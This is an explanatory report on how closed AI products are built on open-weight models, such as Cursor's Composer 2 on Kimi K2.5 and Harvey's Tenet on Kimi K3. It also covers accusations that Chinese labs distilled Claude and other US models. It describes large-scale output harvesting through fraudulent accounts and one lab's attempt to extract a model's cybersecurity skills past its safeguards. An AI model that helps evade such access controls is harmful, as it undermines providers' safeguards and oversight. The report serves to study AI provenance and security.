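# Hidden Dependence of Closed AI Models on Open-Weight Models: Evidence, Lineage Tests and Disclosure

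## How one developer's model becomes part of another's

Companies that sell large language models do not always train them from scratch. Many start from an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further under a licence. The company may then sell the result as a *closed API model*, which outsiders can query through the company's product or application programming interface (API) but cannot inspect. Most of what outsiders know about such a model's ancestry comes from the company. The open-weight model may also derive partly from another developer's closed model, if its own developer used that model's answers as training text.

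People who claim that one model "is really" another, or "comes from" it, can mean several things. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### Weights, training and the probability of a text

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it, usually billions of them, that determine what it outputs for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open-weight when people can freely download, use and modify its weights, even if its developer keeps the training data and code private. The *architecture* is the design around the weights, meaning how many layers of computation there are and how they connect. Two models can share an architecture but have different weights, much as two spreadsheets can share formulas but hold different figures.

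Models do not read letters. A *tokenizer* first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. At each position the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text:

p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the phrase has probability 0.0125. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually quote *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. Here it is about 4.3, as if the model were choosing among roughly four equally likely tokens each time. A low perplexity can mean that the model was trained on the text or something like it, or that the text is easy for any model to predict.

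Training adjusts a model's weights. In *pre-training*, normally the largest stage, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. *Continued pre-training* repeats this on a new mix of text, starting from existing weights. *Fine-tuning* uses a smaller set of worked examples, typically requests with good answers, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can save the cost of pre-training by starting at any later stage with somebody else's weights, called the *base*.

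### The same weights, or altered ones

In the simplest case, a company downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own servers and gives it a new name. The renamed model keeps everything from the original, including its knowledge and security holes. With the same input and settings, both would give the same probabilities to every next token, apart from small numerical differences. Customers seldom get the same settings, though. The company can put hidden instructions (a *system prompt*) before each conversation, change how randomly the model picks among likely tokens, or round the weights to save memory. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Meta, gives an average score across 15 benchmarks of 75.7% for the full-precision model and 74.8% for a version rounded to roughly 4 bits per weight. So a one-point gap in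 benchmark averages between two services does not show that they run different models.

A developer creates *derived weights* by training the base further or altering it in some other way, such as blending it with another model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its closed model Composer 2 by further training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on data that was mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Later training overwrites some of what the base learned, but the new model keeps most of it.

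A developer who builds on another's model usually also keeps its tokenizer, because the weights depend on it. The model stores a row of numbers for each token on the tokenizer's list, and a developer who replaces the list has to retrain those rows. In Muse Glimmer, the input table alone has 202,048 rows of 6,656 numbers, or about 1.34 billion weights.

Derivation also shows in a model's behaviour. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) give a small illustration in *Stemma*, a method for testing whether two models are related. They put 40 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5-7B, a fine-tuned version of it, and Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated. The fine-tuned version chose the same option as its base on 32 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. Unrelated models agree considerably because they know many of the same right answers, so the evidence of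 derivation is the additional agreement. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of derivation, since the unrelated model is also much smaller.

Developers commonly build on other developers' weights, and US and Chinese developers have built on each other's. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues; by September 2025, Chinese models were the base for 63% of the new derived models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. That figure covers only uploaded models, so it leaves out closed products built on the same bases.

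### Training on another model's answers

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The student does not need the teacher's weights and can have a quite different size and architecture.

Muse Glimmer is a well-documented case. Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Its teacher was Muse Spark, a stronger Meta model that outsiders could use only through Meta's API, as Sebastian Raschka noted at the time in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*. The Muse Spark family is no longer wholly closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced downloadable weights on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the version as 1.2.

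The teacher shaped the student from the first stage of training. For 95% of pre-training, Glimmer's target was Muse Spark's view of what might come next, and not simply the next token of a real text. Meta had recorded the scores that Muse Spark gave to its 256 likeliest tokens at each position, and it trained Glimmer to reproduce them by reducing the *KL divergence*, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. In its usual form this is

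Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

where p is the teacher's probability for token x and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree. Such a target carries more information than plain text does, because it ranks the alternatives that the text did not use. It also has a bias, since it leaves out every token below the top 256, and for this reason Meta spent the last 5% of pre-training on real next tokens alone.

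Later the team gathered transcripts of Muse Spark working through tasks during its own reinforcement learning, kept those that had scored above a threshold, and prepared them as training examples for Glimmer. Glimmer then wrote its own attempts, and Muse Spark supplied, token by token, the probabilities it would have given at each point. This second step, called *on-policy distillation*, trains the student model on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

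An outsider could do only some of this, because a customer of a closed model normally gets text back, perhaps with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Distillation between companies therefore mostly means collecting a model's answers and fine-tuning another model on them.

Training on text from another model can be enough to transfer a good deal of its behaviour. To teach Glimmer discretion with personal information, Abtahizadeh and colleagues gave Muse Spark detailed instructions about what to share and what to withhold, recorded the resulting conversations, and deleted the instructions before using the records for training. Glimmer learned the behaviour from the examples without seeing the instructions. In principle, a model could also learn its teacher's faults this way.

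Distillation leaves correspondingly indirect traces, such as turns of phrase, characteristic errors and sometimes the teacher's name. A student model trained on enough of its teacher's transcripts may identify itself as the teacher. Meta discarded every transcript that revealed which model had written it, to keep Glimmer from learning the wrong identity. A distilled model can therefore lack the most obvious sign of its origin even if no one tried to hide it.

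Distillation is not improper in itself. Abtahizadeh and colleagues call it "a dominant paradigm" for making capable small models. They cite DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba, which used the method within its Qwen3 family. DeepSeek made its students by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, so each student derives from the work of two developers. Meta owned both teacher and student, so it needed nobody's permission. Disputes begin when the teacher belongs to a company whose terms forbid using its model this way.

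### Stray text and borrowed designs

A model can also absorb another model's text without anyone intending it. People have posted chatbot answers to forums, blogs and code repositories since late 2022, and developers collect web pages for pre-training. Glimmer's training data runs to 4 January 2026 and includes web documents. Meta filtered these documents with hand-written rules and quality classifiers, and removed duplicates and benchmark questions. A competent chatbot answer could plausibly pass all of those filters. The text absorbed this way is a small sample from many models, weighted towards answers that people liked enough to publish.

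A model trained on thousands of web pages containing a popular assistant's stock phrases or name may repeat them, leaving a trace that resembles the one left by distillation. The two cases should differ in the quantity and focus of the training data, because a deliberate campaign can gather long solutions to chosen problems, which are much rarer on the open web. But an outsider cannot judge either from a single telltale sentence.

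Finally, a developer can borrow an architecture and train its own weights. Published designs circulate freely, and borrowing one can carry over its memory use, speed and perhaps some training efficiency, but not another model's knowledge or habits. Raschka finds Glimmer's design closest to that of Google's Gemma models, but Meta's account of Glimmer's training mentions no use of Gemma's weights or answers. Outward traits are also an unreliable guide to how similar two designs are. By Raschka's figures, Glimmer needs 52 KiB of working memory for each token of a conversation and Gemma 4 31B needs 840 KiB, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, whose design is less similar to Glimmer's, needs 64 KiB. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat two models as unrelated if they are alike only in architecture, training or performance.

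Reports often leave unclear whether a lab started from another model's weights or copied its architecture and trained from scratch. "Built on Llama," for example, can mean either, but the new model is a descendant of Llama only if it started from Llama's weights.

One model can be related to others in several of these ways at once. Glimmer has Muse Spark as its teacher and a design similar to Gemma's. It reuses the tokenizer of Llama 4, an earlier Meta model, but its language model was newly trained, so a shared tokenizer does not by itself prove shared weights. Its image-reading part, about 1.8 billion of its 29.6 billion parameters, kept its existing weights unchanged throughout training. Even with the documentation, there is no single answer to what Glimmer "is based on".

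### The three-step chain

The relations matter most when they form a chain. Suppose company A sells access to a closed model. Company B collects A's answers, trains a model on them and publishes the weights. Company C downloads B's model, trains it further on its own data, and sells the result as a closed product under its own name. B receives only text from A, whose weights never leave its servers, while C receives B's weights. C may never have dealt with A or known that A's model played any part.

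Each step has happened separately. Cursor took the last step when it built a closed product on Kimi K2.5. American developers have accused several Chinese developers of taking the first step, distilling a closed model, without permission. But the chain can also occur without misconduct and within one country. Meta distilled one of its own closed models into Glimmer, which it gave away, so anyone who builds a closed product on Glimmer lawfully completes the chain.

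The worry about such chains can be put as an argument:

1. Some closed products descend from open-weight models made by other developers.
2. Some of those open-weight models descend in turn from other companies' closed models.
3. Flaws and obligations travel along the chain.
4. Buyers and regulators cannot see the chain.
5. Closed products therefore have a hidden dependence on models that their users know nothing about.

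Both premises must concern the same open-weight models. If companies never turned the open-weight models with closed teachers into products, both kinds of descent would still be real, but no full chain would exist.

The third premise covers both flaws and obligations, which may carry over differently from one model to the next. Further training may weaken or remove flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a bias, a security weakness or a gap in its refusals. Obligations are terms in licences and contracts, and whether they bind a company two steps away from the original developer is a legal question. Zhang and colleagues give both flaws and obligations as reasons for wanting provenance tests.

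When a model's lineage is known, assessors can use results from earlier models to judge its risks. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives Glimmer ratings for three kinds of severe risk. Meta inferred two of them, for cyberattacks and loss of control, from the ratings of Muse Spark 1.0, reasoning that Glimmer is the weaker model. Someone assessing a closed product with an undisclosed base has no such earlier results to use.

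*Dependence* goes beyond descent. It means what a model or its maker would lose or suffer if an upstream model were different, flawed or no longer supplied. A company that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running them if their publisher closes down, but it may have no replacement when it needs a better base for its next version.

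## Products confirmed to be built on other developers' open models

The last link of the chain, from an open-weight model to a closed product, is the best documented because several makers have confirmed it themselves, though in varying detail. When Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the closed coding model SWE-1.5 in October 2025, it acknowledged starting from an open-source model but did not name it. Cursor released its first model, Composer 1, the same month. Willison (2025) noted in *Composer* that a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether the model was built on an open one.

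### Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, priced at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Its announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, called the model "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base". A specialist could tell from the word "continued" that Cursor had started from existing weights, but not whether those weights were Cursor's own. The post named no other developer's model, and a later version, which links to the technical report, still names none.

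A developer known as Fynn found the source within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and found a model identifier in an outgoing request that pointed to Kimi. An identifier is weak evidence by itself, since a company can call a model anything, but both companies soon confirmed that the model was built on Kimi.

Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, and explained that Cursor used the model "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, which hosts open models and rents out the hardware to train them. This largely answers the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, but not the complaint that it had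 not told its customers. A Cursor co-founder conceded that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been a mistake. When the technical report came out, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* named Kimi K2.5 in the opening paragraph and thanked the team behind it.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also explains how Cursor chose its base. The team tested three Chinese open-weight models, and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests:

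| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding knowledge (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Error in recreating a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Error in predicting Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 13.81M | 11.75M | 14.11M |

Cursor chose Kimi as its base model for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team deliberately ignored coding-agent benchmarks at this stage, reasoning that later training can drastically change those abilities. So Cursor wanted knowledge and efficiency from the base model and expected to supply much of the agent's behaviour itself. It also had alternatives to Kimi, since it judged that all three candidates it considered performed well.

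Kimi K2.5 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 32 billion out of 1.04 trillion. Cursor did most of the continued pre-training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

Cursor ran reinforcement learning in simulations of real sessions in its own editor, with the same tools. It scored each attempt mainly on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. It added rewards for good communication and penalties for bad habits, such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. A length penalty pushed the model to be quick on easy tasks but let it think for longer on hard ones. This stage updated all of the model's weights, so Composer 2 is a thoroughly altered version of Kimi.

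### Composer 2.5 and its successors

Cursor released the next version, Composer 2.5, on 18 May 2026, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, listed Kimi K2.5 as its base the same day. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, confirms that the new model starts from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as Composer 2. The model is closed, and customers can use it only through Cursor's own products and developer kit. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for further pre-training and fine-tuning.

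Much of the difference between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 comes from more training. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor describes one type of task in which the model has to rebuild a missing feature of a program, and the program's existing tests check the result.

Composer 2.5 is still the newest Composer model. Cursor's later models belong to the Grok family, which it develops with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release new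 models of that size, but it did not say what base they would have. The most recent large model, described in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, has a new base, larger than its predecessor's.

Cursor also has reasons to stop using Kimi. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, according to its Composer page. Faisal reports that Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Anysphere has committed only to exploring this, and the Kimi-based model remains on sale.

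### What a share of compute measures

When Cursor confirmed the origin of Composer 2, Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, added that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from the base, according to eWeek. *Compute* here means the amount of calculation done in training. If B is the compute that went into the base and C is what Cursor added, the base's share is

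s = B / (B + C)

and the total is 1/s times the base's compute. A share of 25% therefore makes the total 4 times B, of which Cursor supplied 3. For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to its own training, which leaves 15% for the base. The total is then about 6.7 times B, and Cursor's part about 5.7. If Cursor counted the same way both times, it nearly doubled its own training between the two versions.

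These figures may well be accurate, although Cursor gives the shares without the totals. They don't show that three quarters of Composer 2's ability, or 85% of its successor's, is Cursor's work.

A given amount of compute usually improves a model less as training goes on. During continued pre-training, Cursor found that the model's prediction error on its codebase fell *log-linearly*, meaning that each doubling of training brought a roughly similar improvement. Suppose all of training followed that pattern, with the base model using compute B and the finished model using 4B in total. Going from a thousandth of B to B takes about ten doublings, while going from B to 4B takes two. The base would then account for most of the improvement despite using a quarter of the compute. Real training is less regular, and Cursor measured only its own run, so the example shows only how far the base's share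 of the improvement can differ from its share of the compute.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate entire attempts, sometimes hundreds of actions long, before they can be scored. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the resulting weight changes as small. After each step, the difference between the old and new weights compresses to a handful of gigabytes, for a model that would fill about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Many small steps can add up to a large change, but the amount of compute used is a poor measure of how much the weights changed.

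The value of the later training also depends on the base. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Cursor used, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the training signal for attempt i is its score minus the group's average:

rᵢ − r̄

If every attempt fails and scores the same, the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a type of task 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Partial credit reduces this effect, but the same training could well have achieved much less on a weaker base model. Because the training's contribution depends on the base model's, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

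Cursor has evidence that its training gave Composer 2 new abilities. During training, the model's average score rose, and so did the share of tasks it solved at least once in many attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If that were all that had happened, only the average score should have risen.

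A direct comparison with the base is more informative than the compute share, and Cursor published one:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and runs in the same environment it used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 beats its base by 8.6 points in Cursor's setup but by only 0.7 points if Moonshot's figure for the base is right. Depending on the test and the setup, Kimi alone reached between 59% and 99% of Composer 2's score. These percentages do not measure the base's share of Composer 2's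 capability either, because the tasks the base could already solve were probably the easier ones, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the base contributed a quarter of it.

Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2, so its lead of 6.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench must come from Cursor's additional and improved training. In a similar experiment, Cursor gave a small Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Both comparisons vary Cursor's training and keep the base fixed, so neither measures what the base contributes. To measure that, Cursor would have to put several bases through the same later training. It tested three candidate bases beforehand but reported final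 results for only one.

The compute share still helps estimate what it would cost Cursor to do without Moonshot. If Cursor could train an equally good base model with as much compute as Moonshot used, its own training bill would have been about a third higher for Composer 2 and 18% higher for Composer 2.5. That would be expensive but affordable for a large company, which would also need the data and expertise.

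### Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, announced its first model, Tenet, in August 2026. The announcement, *Tenet Research Preview*, describes Tenet as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with further training for long legal tasks, done with Fireworks AI. Tenet is proprietary, and Harvey's description of it as a "post-trained open-weight model" refers to the model it was built from.

Harvey altered the weights much more lightly than Cursor did. It used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W frozen and trains a small addition to them:

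W′ = W + BA

B and A are two thin matrices with an inner dimension, or *rank*, of 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that means training about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the full 16.8 million. All of Kimi K3's original weights are still in the model, and removing the addition would recover them exactly.

The training used about 1,750 invented legal assignments, each with documents and a marking scheme written by experts, and ran on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, such a run almost certainly used well below a third of the compute spent on the original model, which is the rough threshold in EU guidance for a significant modification. Besides building Tenet on the weights of one Kimi model, Harvey used another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, to grade Tenet's attempts during training, which partly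 set the standard of legal work that Tenet was trained to meet.

According to Fireworks AI, Tenet completed 19.7% of the held-out tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, against 10.8% for Kimi K3. The score nearly doubled after a light modification, which is further evidence that measured gains need not correspond to compute shares. But a task counts as completed only if the work meets every criterion, and tasks have about 50 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, raising the pass rate for each one from 95.7% to 96.8% would produce the whole difference.

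The comparison also depends heavily on how the test is run. Harvey took the base model's score from an outside tester, Vals, but ran its own test of Tenet, with one extra tool. Moonshot's Kimi site cites a test by Artificial Analysis in which the unmodified Kimi K3 scored 26.7%, higher than Tenet did in Harvey's test. On another benchmark, Mercor's test of corporate legal work, Fireworks AI reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0%. But Harvey acknowledges that Kimi K3 reaches 67.5% when run in Harvey's own software, so more than half of that gain came from the software around the model.

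Tenet performed about as well as Kimi K3 on tests of legal knowledge rather than long tasks. On the hard part of one such test, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that Harvey does not consider statistically significant. Tenet's legal knowledge therefore seems to come mostly from Moonshot's training, and Harvey mainly improved how the model uses it.

Tenet's effect on Harvey's finances is harder to isolate. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, as customers made much more use of its agents and Harvey paid other companies for the models behind them. It reports from the same sources that margins turned positive after Harvey launched Tenet and made "other changes to how it uses AI". Those other changes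 may explain much of the recovery, because Harvey called Tenet a research preview at launch and spoke of bringing the work into production later.

### An open label and an open model

Humain, a Saudi AI company, built its model humain-m3 on the weights of MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The "m3" in its name is a clue to the source, so its origin is unlikely to surprise people as Composer 2's did.

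Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in the first round of fine-tuning for its model Inkling, which makes Inkling a case of distillation. It released Inkling as an open-weight model, so a company that sells a closed product based on Inkling would have a Chinese model in the product's lineage even though it had downloaded only an American one. Because Kimi K2.5 is also open-weight, Inkling is not an example of an open model trained on a closed one.

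### Why companies take this route

Cost is the most obvious reason to build on an open model. At launch, Composer 2 cost a tenth as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* lists at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A company that resells a closed model has to pay its supplier for every customer request. If it runs its own copy of a model, it pays for the computers instead, and it can train the model to use fewer tokens. Harvey rewarded Tenet for using fewer tokens and got a better model than plain Kimi K3 for about the same running cost. By Fireworks AI's figures, an average benchmark task cost $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with Kimi K3.

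The supplier of a model may also be a competitor. Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both offer their own coding products. According to Constantin, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, and Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, while developing Claude Code. Harvey's position is more unusual because OpenAI is one of its investors. A downloaded model can't be withdrawn in the same way, but it gives only partial independence. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needed its Opus model for the hardest tasks.

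Starting from an open model also saves time. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes Cursor's approach as top-down. Cursor got a useful model sooner by skipping pre-training. A specialist product also needs less from its model than a general one does. Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI argue there that a model's weights have limited capacity, and that devoting all of it to one job makes the model better at that job and cheaper to run.

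These reasons can also apply to building on non-Chinese models. Abridge, for example, is building a clinical model on open weights from the American company Nvidia, Constantin reports. Chinese models are common in the confirmed cases because they offer a good combination of quality and price. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly attributes the spread of Chinese models in the US to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. It finds no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

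### Companies that say nothing

Confirmed cases cannot show how common the practice is. Cursor confirmed its base model only after a user found the model's identifier, and a slightly different setup on Cursor's servers would have kept the identifier hidden. Other companies may have routed their traffic more carefully or have customers who never check.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees learned from company documents, briefings and written answers that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor the food delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Open licences allow this, so there may be no contract or payment to trace. The committees describe their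 three cases, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, as "illustrative, not exhaustive". They conclude in their joint report that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of that use is hard to track.

A company's silence about how it built its model is not evidence that it used another developer's, because a company that trained from scratch may also stay silent to protect its methods. The confirmed cases are mostly specialist products from companies that had no large pre-trained model of their own, and none is a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They show that well-funded companies do build closed products on open models and that customers may not learn of it until someone investigates, but they can't be used to estimate how many other closed models have a similar origin.

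## Accusations of distillation between American and Chinese developers

The claim that open-weight models were themselves distilled from closed ones rests mainly on accusations. The accuser usually owns the closed model and has the records of its use, but only the accused company knows what went into its training data. These accusations also tend to combine separate claims: that a company collected another model's answers, that it trained a model on them, and that the training made the model noticeably better. There can be good evidence that a company collected the answers but none about how much they helped.

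### Anthropic's counts

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. None of the three had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

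A threat report that the company published in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
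| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place over only two weeks, so its daily rate was probably higher than Moonshot's. Anthropic gives no new count for MiniMax or SenseTime because its accusations against them are different. It accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It links MiniMax to a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, and infers that MiniMax set up the company to harvest the exchanges.

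Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and patterns in the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model midway through that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific. An ordinary customer might ask Claude many coding questions but would have little reason to send variations of one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

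Anthropic published its counts, its grounds for attribution and an approximate example of the prompts. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot verify the counts or attributions. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusations, because the accused developers are its competitors and it used the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

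The counts also include many exchanges that were not training examples. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against marking schemes, and Alibaba used it to help build its training systems. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected.

In the September report, Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing Claude off as their own models. It says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If this is right, some people who paid for Kimi were using Claude, and anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been partly testing Claude. People who ran Kimi's downloaded weights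 on their own computers would not have been affected. Anthropic does not estimate what share of Moonshot's traffic these requests made up.

### Other American accusations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House select committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites Google's description of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning. The report notes that Google did not explicitly identify anyone, though elsewhere the report lists Google among the companies that traced campaigns to particular Chinese entities with high confidence. Because Google's account names no developer, it supports only the general claim that such campaigns happen.

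The White House made its own accusation in July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to DW (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original improvements to the model's architecture. That denial could be true even if Moonshot had collected some of Claude's answers.

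The claim about Fable 5 has less support than the general claim about Claude. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks would be enough for some fine-tuning on a new teacher model's answers, but not for much of a very large model's pre-training. In its September report, Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in those ten days went to its Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted sister models. That appears to be Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, which Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards.

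On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) broadened the accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The American agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges ..." from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

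The agencies also name individual models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the alleged sources for DeepSeek as four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4. It counts 18 American models for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3. Grok 4 came out about six months after DeepSeek's R1, so the DeepSeek list must cover later updates as well as the models that made the company famous.

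The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not be independent of it, because Anthropic shares technical evidence with other developers and the authorities.

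### Distillation that Chinese researchers described themselves

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Chinese publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published its findings on 17 November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's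 plans for coordinating AI agents to help train a small model.

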